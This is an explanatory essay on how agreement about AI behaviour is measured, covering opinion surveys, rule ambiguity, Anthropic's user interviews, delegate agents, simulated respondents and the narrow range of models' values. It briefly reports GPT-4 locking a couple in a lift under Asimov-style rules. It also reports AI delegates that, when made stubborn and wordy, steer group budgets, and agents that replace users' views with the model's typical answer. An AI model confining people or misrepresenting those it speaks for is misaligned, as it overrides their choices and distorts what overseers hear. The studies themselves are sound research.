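The specific statements also raised new considerations. Prothro and Grigg infer that people who would silence a communist were reacting to communism, since they endorsed free speech in general. These people may have meant what they said about free speech and still given it less weight than opposing communism.

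Answers about specific cases can also fail to predict what people do. In Tallahassee, 42% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. A few months earlier, a Black candidate had campaigned for the office, and white residents had made no effort to stop the campaign.

*Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (McClosky, 1964) examined the same question using surveys of several thousand people, some of them politically active. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, both the politically active respondents and the others overwhelmingly supported abstract principles, but support for specific applications was much lower. Hicks, McKee and Smith repeated 26 of the questions in 2016 for *Contemporary Views of Liberal Democracy and the 2016 Presidential Election* (2020). They found that Americans had become more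 tolerant on racial and ethnic equality but more hostile to some standard rules of democratic procedure.

More recent surveys also find the gap. Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre (2024), in *Democracy Hypocrisy*, report that over 80% of Americans call democracy a good system, but only 27% gave the pro-democracy answer every time across 30 questions and several years. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because someone with a 96% chance of giving the democratic answer to each question, independently, would have only a 29% chance of a perfect record. It is better to compare the same people's answers under different presidents. In 2022, under Biden, 92% of Republicans supported congressional oversight of the president, but only 65% of them had done so in 2019, under Trump. Democrats' answers on oversight and media scrutiny differed by 6 points between the two presidencies.

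The pattern also appears outside the United States. The Future of Free Speech's *Who Cares about Free Speech* found that support for the principle of free speech averaged about 90% across 33 countries in 2021, but fell substantially when the questions mentioned offence to religion or minorities. The Future of Free Speech (2025) found the same in most countries in a later round. In a survey of 38 countries, Pew Research Center found that a median of 35% would accept public statements offensive to their own religion, compared with 77% in the United States.

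### One question, two answers

These surveys compare a principle with several cases that raise issues of their own. An experiment can come closer to asking the same question in two ways. In 2007 the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before. They asked some people whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about a man in the same universe who killed his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72% of them said he was fully morally responsible.

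If nobody in that universe can be responsible, then neither can the murderer, so at least one of these majorities must be wrong, though it is not obvious which. People can reason calmly about the abstract question, while the case may bring out a conviction they had overlooked.

The case was also far more shocking than the question. When Nichols and Knobe compared two specific crimes in the same universe, 64% held a rapist fully responsible, but only 23% said the same of a man who cheated on his taxes. How specific a case is may therefore affect people's judgments less than how upsetting it is. This complicates any comparison between a rule about "users in distress" and the story of a frightened girl. To isolate the effect of generality, researchers would need cases that are specific but not especially moving.

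People can also keep a principle and change what they count as a breach of it. In experiments by the political scientist Krishnarajan, people tended to see a politician's undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it promoted policies they wanted. They also found ways to call behaviour that broke no rules undemocratic when it promoted policies they disliked. Two parties could both sincerely endorse democracy before and after a dispute without agreeing on which side had violated it.

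### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreements" in the 1990s for agreements that leave something important unsettled. The drafters of a constitution may agree on a principle, such as protecting free speech, without agreeing on what it covers. People may also agree on an outcome for different reasons, such as that the government should protect endangered species. Sunstein was especially interested in agreement on outcomes because it lets judges decide a case without first settling which moral theory is correct, and the losing side loses only that case.

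Left and right agree closely about everyday wrongs, but agreement on specific cases can be shallow, just as agreement on principles can. Suppose three people agree that a rare plant should be saved, one because it may yield a medicine, another because its valley depends on it, and a third because God made it. If the next species is a beetle with no known use, in a valley that would do well without it, only the third person still has a reason to save it.

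Each kind of agreement therefore needs its own test. Researchers can test agreement on a principle by checking whether people apply it the same way. They can test agreement on a case by changing one detail at a time and checking whether people still agree. A company that trains a chatbot needs both tests, because the chatbot will face cases that nobody has voted on.

### What AI guidelines had in common

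The first large body of written agreement about AI concerned principles. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

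Later that year the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that this convergence might be hiding deep political and moral disagreement. Medical ethics relies on similarly broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability when they fail. AI developers had much less of all this, so shared principles would guide them less.

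Both papers came out before chatbots were widely used. Companies have since written much longer rules for their models, so researchers can now check how much readers differ when they apply the same text.

### The same rule, different rulings

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 was told it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A deadly virus was spreading outside, and a couple insisted on going down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in, but later let them out on the grounds that keeping them any longer would do more harm than good. The same laws could support either decision.

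He and colleagues then had a panel of language models judge whether replies complied with written principles, using 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The models were more likely to disagree when a principle was ambiguous. Some principles in Anthropic's public constitution project, such as choosing the "most acceptable" response, gave them very little guidance.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Clifford and colleagues that different executors of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. If each judgement was a choice between two answers, executors would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 73% is a little less than halfway from chance to complete agreement.

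Dong and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of ambiguity for any rule. Raters with different viewpoints look at a set of difficult cases and say whether the rule permits each one and whether it prohibits it. If x is the average judgement that a case is allowed, from 0 to 1, the disagreement on that case is

d = 4x(1 − x)

When everyone gives the same clear verdict, d is 0. A nine-to-one split gives 0.36, a seven-to-three split gives 0.84, and an even split gives 1. The rule's ambiguity is the average of d over all the cases.

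The measure also counts a rule as ambiguous when it does not address a case. Suppose students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. A rater may answer that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, which counts as 0.5. If every rater gives that answer, d is 1, the maximum, even though the raters agree. This suits very general principles, which often do not address a case at all, but it means that a high d does not always indicate a dispute.

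Dong and colleagues mostly used language models as raters. They compared the results with human judgements only for university speech rules, where the two sets of scores were substantially correlated. They also wrote policies that sounded decisive but led to disagreement. Their measure identified these policies, but asking a language model to rate each text's ambiguity did not. A decisive tone therefore doesn't reliably show that people will apply a rule in the same way.

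### Does vagueness win support?

Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and did not find that ambiguous statements attracted broader support. They had expected broader support because people can agree on an ambiguous statement now and postpone the argument about specific cases. Ambiguity instead seemed to weaken strong agreement without persuading opponents.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about vague consensus, but much of the worry remains. A general statement isn't necessarily ambiguous. "AI should never discuss medicine" is very general but fairly clear, while "this reply is too pushy" concerns one case and is open to dispute. The statements in a public discussion also cover different subjects. If people write vaguely about the most divisive subjects, vagueness could increase support within each subject and still show no relationship with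 support overall. A better test would compare several versions of the same statement.

Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a tool that allows such comparisons. They asked 44 American university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring domestic or foreign workers. A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how much each would support a policy, and the students revised their drafts to raise the total predicted support. Some students could hear clips of the interviewees explaining their views, and the rest saw only the predicted support.

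The researchers scored the content of each policy separately from its support. For specificity, they used a scale from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone could agree | Make the economy better |
| 1 | A direction only | Raise the minimum wage |
| 2 | At least one definite condition or number | Raise the minimum wage to $15 |
| 3 | Several connected details | Raise it to $18, with a tax on the top 1% to fund it and payments to small businesses |

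They combined this with a score from 0 to 2 for giving reasons (J) and a score of 0 or 1 for acknowledging other perspectives (P). With specificity as S, the quality of a valid proposal is

Q = (S/3 + J/2 + P)/3

A proposal to raise the wage to $15 because workers cannot afford basic necessities scores 2 for specificity, 2 for reasons and 0 for other perspectives, so its quality score is about 0.56. A statement that wages should be fair scores 0, no matter how many people like it.

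Predicted support rose from around 50% to between 70% and 75% in both groups. Average quality was 0.46 for students who heard the interviewees and 0.35 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Most of the difference came from acknowledging other perspectives, and specificity hardly differed (1.68 against 1.57). So the experiment shows that a score for support can miss large differences in content, but not that vaguer proposals win more support. Students still had an incentive to be vague, and one without access to the interviews described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement". A model predicted the support, and real people might have noticed the attempt to hide the meaning.

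### How much does a statement rule out?

Statements score higher on the specificity scale if they include numbers or conditions, even when these rule out very little. For example, a proposal to raise the minimum wage by at least one cent would score 2 because it contains a number, but it allows almost every policy that "raise the minimum wage" allows. A more direct measure is the share of realistic options that a statement excludes.

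Here is an invented example. A woman tells a chatbot that she has decided to stop chemotherapy and asks for help with a letter to her doctor. Researchers collect 20 possible replies from several models and human writers. Two groups that usually disagree then judge which replies each of four statements would exclude, and a reply counts as excluded only if most people in both groups say so. Finally, the researchers show each statement to a separate random sample from each group and ask for approval:

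| Statement | Replies excluded | Group A approves | Group B approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should respect people's autonomy. | 2 of 20 (10%) | 96% | 94% |
| AI should not pressure adults about their own medical treatment. | 8 of 20 (40%) | 88% | 70% |
| AI should help adults carry out a decision to refuse treatment, and mention alternatives at most once. | 14 of 20 (70%) | 74% | 41% |
| The best reply is number 17, which drafts the letter and suggests asking the doctor about milder treatment. | 19 of 20 (95%) | 70% | 64% |

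As the share of excluded replies rises, group A's approval falls gradually. Group B's approval falls steeply from 94% to 41%, then rises to 64%.

The first statement has almost unanimous support but settles little. Group A might think it rules out nine replies, including any that urge the woman to reconsider, while Group B might think it rules out six, including any that leave her uninformed about her options. If only two replies are on both lists, the groups agree on ruling out only those two.

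Some decline in approval is logical, because anyone who accepts the third statement should also accept the second. If people are consistent, the third cannot have more support than the second. A decline by itself therefore doesn't show that agreement on the general principle is an illusion. How steeply approval falls matters, as does whether it falls in one group before the other.

The rise at the end is possible because approving reply 17 does not commit anyone to the general rule. Members of group B may like the reply because it mentions milder treatment, while members of group A like it because it respects the woman's decision. This is Sunstein's agreement on an outcome. Researchers would have missed this agreement if they had asked only about the third statement. If they had asked only about the first, they would have reported 94% agreement and learned very little about what the chatbot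 should write.

One weakness of this measure is that it depends on the list of replies. Adding 20 plainly abusive replies would raise the first statement's share from 10% to 55%, because it would then exclude 22 of 40, even though nobody's views had changed. To prevent this, researchers could keep only the replies that at least some participants would choose, since excluding replies nobody wants doesn't settle any disagreement.

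### What general agreement is good for

A broad principle can still narrow a dispute. In the example, both groups have given up two replies and can bargain over the other 18. A shared principle also gives people a premise to argue from later. Prothro and Grigg's respondents agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. Many of them opposed the obvious applications, but civil rights campaigners could appeal to the principle they had accepted. The greater tolerance that Hicks and colleagues found in 2016 is consistent with such appeals having worked, though it has many other possible causes.

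Lawmakers often leave a text vague on purpose. He and colleagues note that drafters are more willing to pass a law when each can keep a preferred meaning, and that open wording can be applied to circumstances nobody foresaw. But vagueness can also cause serious problems. Dong and colleagues give the example of Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by barely a percentage point on a question that left real doubt about what a "yes" would authorise. Canada later gave its House of Commons the power to judge, before a vote, whether such a question is clear enough.

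The law can tolerate vague wording partly because courts and agencies later settle its meaning, give reasons and follow earlier decisions. He et al. point out that AI training has no comparable institutions. A model has to interpret a vague principle to apply it, and the people who approved the principle may never find out which meaning it used.

They propose rewriting ambiguous rules until different judges apply them alike, and telling the judges how to interpret what remains unclear. Both steps made the models' judgements significantly more consistent. But judges can apply a rule consistently even if the public doesn't agree with it, so a clearer rule needs a new vote. In the invented example, replacing the first statement with the third would give the chatbot much better guidance but cut group B's approval from 94% to 41%.

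## Whose agreement is being measured?

If 94% of participants approve a rule for chatbots, the result may not hold for a whole country. Whether it does depends on how the organisers recruited the participants, who dropped out before the end and, in some recent systems, whether the participants were people.

### Random samples, panels and volunteers

For a random sample, researchers draw names by chance from the whole population, which makes the likely error easy to estimate. If a share p of n people give an answer, the true share will usually be within 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For an even split among 1,000 people, that is about 3 percentage points. The formula assumes everyone drawn takes part, so refusals make even a random sample less reliable.

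Many online studies use quota samples instead. A polling firm starts with people who have signed up to answer surveys, then takes enough from each group to match the census. Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans had quotas in each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. It had none for political party or interest in technology, and everyone on YouGov's panel is online and willing to fill in questionnaires. The survey is a reasonable guide to national opinion if panel members think like other people of the same age and education. Its 0.6-point margin of error does not include any error caused by differences between them.

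A self-selected sample consists of whoever accepts an open invitation. If 40% of the public is enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are twice as likely as other people to accept, enthusiasts will make up 57% of the sample, whatever its size. Volunteers' answers can show that a view exists and why people hold it, but not how common it is.

### Small groups, silence and dropouts

As with the objectors to a group statement, a view held by 10% of people will be missing from 59% of random groups of five (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Put 500 people into 100 such groups, and about 59 groups will be unanimous although 50 people disagree with the majority. The table gives the chance that a minority view is missing from a group:

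| Share of people with the view | Groups of 3 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 28% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 1% |

In the first batch of Habermas Machine experiments, 38.6% of groups ended with everyone on the same side. If about 17% of people dissented on every question, random groups of five would be unanimous about that often. The comparison is rough, because opinion was more divided on some questions than others and group members influenced one another. But it shows that unanimous groups can be fairly common even when one person in six disagrees with the majority. Researchers can avoid missing this dissent by counting people across all the groups.

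Measured agreement can also rise because participants drop out. Suppose 60 of 100 participants support a statement. If 5 supporters and 15 opponents leave before the final vote, support rises to 69%, though nobody has changed their mind.

People who stay but keep quiet are harder to count. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle in a text chat. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The share of groups that reached full agreement is 24% if these participants' last recorded answers are included and 57% if only people who posted are counted. The puzzle had a correct answer, so it was not a dispute about values, but anyone measuring agreement in a group with silent members has to decide whether to count them.

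Some people will not join an exercise run by AI. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) found that people who already used AI and viewed it favourably were more satisfied with every AI-run process they tried. This evidence is indirect, because anyone who refuses to deal with AI would not have signed up for the study. It still suggests that an AI-run consultation about AI will miss some of the people with the strongest objections.

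### What 80,508 Claude users wanted

The largest AI-run interview project has this problem. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes the results.

The interviewer asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. It based its follow-up questions on their answers. Claude then put each person's main hope into one category and their worries into as many as applied. Nearly all the hopes fell into nine categories, which Anthropic relates to a few broader aims, roughly as follows:

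| Broader aim | Categories |
|---|---|
| More room for life | Life management (13.5%), free time (11.1%), financial independence (9.7%) |
| Better work | Professional excellence (18.8%), entrepreneurship (8.7%) |
| Personal growth | Personal transformation (13.7%), learning (8.4%) |
| Making things or improving the world | Societal transformation (9.4%), creative expression (5.6%) |

Two respondents picked at random would share one of the nine categories about 12% of the time, and one of the four broader aims about 26% of the time. Anthropic also concludes that most of the hopes "collapse into an underlying desire" for AI to help people live better, and at that level almost everyone agrees. The answers are the same in all three cases, and agreement rises only because the categories get broader.

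The interviewer also encouraged broader answers. Many people began by talking about productivity. When it asked what they hoped to gain from that, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. Time with family may well have been the real reason, but people may also offer a more admirable reason when asked for a deeper one, and few would say they don't want time with their family.

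The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%), while 11% had no worries. Claude rated 67% of respondents as positive about AI overall.

Anthropic argues that hope and fear about AI often occur in the same person, so people don't divide into optimists and pessimists. Those who valued AI's emotional support, for instance, were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The strength of the link between a hope and the matching fear varied by topic, which Anthropic takes as evidence that question order did not create the link. This is a fair reply to the objection about question order, but people who see only harm in AI are unlikely to have Claude accounts, so the sample leaves out most of the pessimists.

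YouGov asked users and non-users the same questions, so its survey gives some idea of how much this matters. Among Americans who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. A sample of only daily users would have understated the national figure of 64%.

The interviews are better suited to suggesting explanations for other researchers to test. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people in occupations where Claude is used more were more concerned about job losses. But Claude inferred those occupations from what people happened to mention, and Anthropic recommends checking the findings with surveys that use direct questions.

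### Does agreement in one country hold in others?

At least 60% of interview respondents were positive about AI in every country that Anthropic reports, but their worries varied more by region. Lack of regulation concerned 18% of respondents in North America but 12% in East Asia, and surveillance and privacy concerned 17% in Western Europe but 7% in East Asia. Respondents in East Asia were more likely than average to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% had no worries, compared with 8% in North America.

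These differences are between Claude users, who may be a more unusual group in some countries than in others. Anthropic suggests that early adopters, who tend to be enthusiastic, may explain part of the optimism in poorer countries. The worldwide totals also depend heavily on rich regions, since nearly half of the respondents were from North America and Western Europe and only about 2,000 were from sub-Saharan Africa.

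Ordinary surveys allow a better test. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how well various sources predict a population's answers, expressed as the number of randomly chosen respondents who would be equally accurate. Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, another population's real answers to the same question were only as accurate as 10 respondents, and the average answer to other questions with the same options was as accurate as 8. If a country is split 60 to 40, a poll of ten people typically misses by about 15 points, enough to make the majority look like a minority.

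This is consistent with the close match Schwartz and Bardi found between nations, since people who rank values the same way can still make opposite choices. Like wording effects, an error of this size matters most when the majority is narrow.

The Habermas Machine experiments took place in Britain, while the abortion trial and Anthropic's public constitution project included only Americans. Results from a single country may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI's study of model behaviour covered 19 countries but averaged only about 50 people in each, too few to measure agreement within any one country very precisely.

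### Delegates that negotiate for people

Recruiting more people is expensive, and they have limited time. Anthis and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, therefore tested "pluralistic agents", AI delegates that interview people and then negotiate on their behalf. In their study, published in November 2026, 746 Americans helped to set budgets for AI safety. The privacy budget, for example, had to be divided between requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, using less data and giving people ownership of it. Each person tried three methods, in random order and on different topics:

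- They discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents that played other people.
- A delegate interviewed them and then discussed the budget with other agents.
- A single model interviewed them and set the budget on its own.

Participants gave average satisfaction ratings of 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model. Most preferred to take part themselves. They rated the delegate slightly less fair, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, delegates closed a little over half of the gap.

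In this study, "taking part" meant talking to machines. None of the participants tried a discussion among humans, and when the researchers asked them to compare one with a delegate, opinion was evenly split.

Delegates can also distort the outcome. The researchers ran 5,947 further discussions in which models also played the people being represented, using invented character sketches called personas. They compared the budget each persona wanted with the one its group adopted. If a persona wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives 25 to each priority, the differences add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the budgets are 80% similar.

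Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their personas told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their wishes as numbers. In a repeat of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, a persona's own group adopted a budget 6.2 points closer to its wishes than other groups did. Every ten extra words per message brought the budget another 0.36 points closer. Going from 5 words to 100 therefore brought it about 3.4 points closer, more than half the effect of having a delegate in the group.

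People would have a reason to make their delegates stubborn and talkative. Participants with less cooperative delegates were more inclined to prefer using a delegate over taking part themselves, and one person with a milder delegate complained that it had been "steamrolled". If experienced users learn to do this, groups may still reach agreement, but on terms closer to what those users want.

In an earlier stage of the project, the agents held 1,000 discussions to write rules for large teams of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because they already agreed. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 how well the rules represented their perspective, personas gave their own group's rules 4.65 and still gave 3.97 to the rules of a group in which they had no delegate. The researchers then switched from rules to budgets, because more money for one priority means less for another,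 and disagreements appeared. The personas were not real people, but exercises with real people could make the same switch.

### When the person is absent

On the public platform *Habermolt*, agents can join discussions while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and writes opinions from that memory. The developers measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each discussion were. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that agents fill gaps in what they know about a user with the model's usual answer.

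Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so their silence should not count as endorsement.

*Habermolt* also compared ten ways of writing a group statement. The platform's own method, in which agents propose and rank statements, did best at representing the agents' opinions. But two language models that rated how easily a policymaker could act on the results gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the statements as much less representative when the model was told to be specific, and the other rated them as only slightly less so. It is therefore still unclear how much representativeness is lost by being specific.

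### Simulated people

Unlike a delegate, which at least starts from an interview, a simulated respondent is based only on a description of a person, such as their age, education and region, and the model guesses the rest.

Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models to predict the results of surveys. On older surveys, each model's predictions were as informative as answers from between 6 and 23 respondents. On recent polls, mostly from the United States and Western Europe, the range was 7 to 49. Even the best model was equivalent to only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of Africa and Latin America. Combining all sixteen did little better than the best one alone (25 respondents against 23), because the models tend to make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Several models that agree about public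 opinion therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Simulated people are also too alike. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave a model profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and had it answer national survey questions as each of them. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people matched in the same way. On one question, virtually all the simulated people put flexible working for parents ahead of higher parental leave payments, while the real public was split 61% to 39%.

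Jang and colleagues also imitated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They based 498 agents on the survey records of real people. Among those who took a side, 59% of the real panel ended in favour of finishing the reactors. With each of the six models tested, the simulated panel ended with a majority against. Agents that never saw anyone else's arguments changed their minds in much the same way, so the discussion probably contributed little.

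Starting agents from people's real opinions does not prevent excessive agreement either. Shao gave agents the answers that participants in the logic puzzle had held before their discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had posted, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated groups, depending on the model's settings.

A transcript can look convincing despite these failures. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five models with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. The models scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But the models' answers were closer together before the discussion than the assembly members' answers were, with scores of about 6.5 and 18.8 on a measure of spread.

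Flechtner also ran a pilot of 60 discussions in which the models received profiles based on clusters of real answers. Their starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. After deliberating, real participants moved closer on which policies they preferred and, to a lesser extent, on the considerations behind them. The simulated participants moved closer on the considerations, but their policy preferences stayed as far apart as before. The pilot was small, but it suggests that giving models more varied opinions does not make those opinions shift as people's do.

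Simulated people may still be useful for testing a questionnaire or finding arguments that the organisers have missed. But their agreement neither shows nor creates agreement among real people, because they can agree on a view that no real person has held.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers that does not force its simulated people to agree. Its agents represent groups that a policy would affect. They object to specific arguments, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes the point. If no agreement emerges, the tool reports the remaining positions and the reasons for them instead of presenting a bland compromise as consensus. It then assesses each position by several sets of values, such as the UN's development goals. But unless the user chooses the groups, a language model does, and any group it overlooks has no agent to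 raise objections. The paper does not report a test with real participants, and it warns against treating the results as a consultation of the population.

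## How much of the agreement comes from the model itself?

Simulated people agree too easily because a model supplies all their opinions. Real participants bring their own, but a model may still interview them, write for them or summarise what they wrote. It can add agreement in three ways:

- It can put a typical opinion in place of an unusual one.
- It can leave minority points out of a summary.
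- It can move the people who read its text or talk to it towards its own view.

### Typical opinions in place of unusual ones

Researchers first looked for models' opinions by giving them surveys. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues gave several language models questions from American opinion polls and found that the models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Durmus and other colleagues then gave one model questions from international surveys and found that its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

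*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) looked at people's reasons as well as their verdicts. It used 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgements from readers. Ten models judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The models' verdicts closely matched the readers' when nearly all readers agreed. When readers were almost evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was off by about 34 percentage points on average, usually because a model kept giving the same answer. An even split among people could therefore look like a majority of more than 80% in a model's verdicts.

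The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in every explanation into 60 categories. These were the models' five most common values:

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |

The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. These figures imply that two randomly chosen mentions would be of the same value about 10% of the time for models and 2% to 3% of the time for people. If a system replaced people's reasons with the ones a model would have given, people would appear to share values roughly four times as often as they do.

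That is an extreme case, because a model that restates someone's reason still has the person's own words to work from. But it is another reason to check GPT-4's values cards in the abortion trial against the transcripts. The most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". That card may well be accurate, since autonomy is an obvious thing to care about in that situation. But autonomy is also the value that models produce most often, so it may have come from GPT-4.

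Models can miss specific interests as well as unusual values. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million public comments on American federal regulations, then asked language models how they would change proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched comments that people had made. The models criticised proposals in general terms and rarely offered the citations or personal experience that people did. For most models, agreement was highest with government commenters (up to 68% of their claims) and lowest with labour unions (as little as 26%). Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew. If many workers asked a chatbot to draft their comments and submitted its first version, an agency might receive few of the arguments that unions make.

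The narrow range of reasons is partly fixable. Russo and colleagues drew sets of values from the reasons people had given on each topic and told the models to reason with those values. This improved the match with human judgements by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. The method needs a large collection of human reasons, which the organisers of a consultation on a new subject may not have.

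### Do different models write alike?

Using several models may not cancel out the habits of any one of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

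These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high answers with different ideas on the same subject usually score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that pairs of answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared subject doesn't explain all of their similarity. People also tend to say that time is a river, but neither team compared the models with people.

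Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how strong the effect is, but their own data show a lot of repetition. Among 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% included a river. If three models each independently chose a river 80% of the time, all three would do so in about half of attempts (0.8³ = 0.51). Someone who consulted all three could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

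### A shared core of values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored both sets of answers on Schwartz's ten types of value. The people fell into five broad groups. Most of the leading models were closest to the smallest group, which made up 10.5% of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

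In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 between people. For 11 of the 21 models listed, repeated answers also varied less than the answers within any national group. The researchers conclude that training concentrates models' values in an idealised core instead of reproducing human diversity.

Their table has exceptions. The answers of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, varied about three times as much as the closed models' average, and both models were much nearer to the human mean. Doubao 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, was nearer still. Training therefore commonly produces the core, but not inevitably. It is also hard to compare the spread of one model's answers with the spread of a nation's opinions, because a model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated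 to values.

### Measured values change with the prompt

A language model works by continuing a text, so anything in its prompt can affect its answer, including the order of the options and the instruction to choose one. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a popular political questionnaire. Most earlier studies that used the questionnaire had forced models to pick one of its multiple-choice answers. Models answered differently when the researchers left them free not to choose, forced a choice in another way, reworded a statement, or let them reply at length.

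Later work suggests that the order of the options often matters more than the wording. In tests of four open models, *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports an average consistency score of 0.41 when the options were reordered and 0.91 when the question was paraphrased. Questions about beliefs were less stable than questions with a correct answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinionated text. In most cases, reversing the options reversed the mixture's apparent effect on how closely the models agreed with the target opinions. Larger models are generally steadier, according to a review of earlier work in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), but they are still sensitive to both wording and order.

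Not every test finds a large effect of order. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, reports that reversing the options changed models' average scores by only about 0.03. This is compatible with the other results because individual answers can flip in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged. An authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions to the model) had a much larger effect, moving most models from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them.

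When Zhang and colleagues described situations involving economic pressure, social norms, danger or hierarchy, models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, but their scores for benevolence and universalism hardly changed. People in most nations also rate benevolence and universalism among their highest values. If a group statement appeals to kindness and equality, it may therefore be hard to tell whether the appeal came from the participants or from the model.

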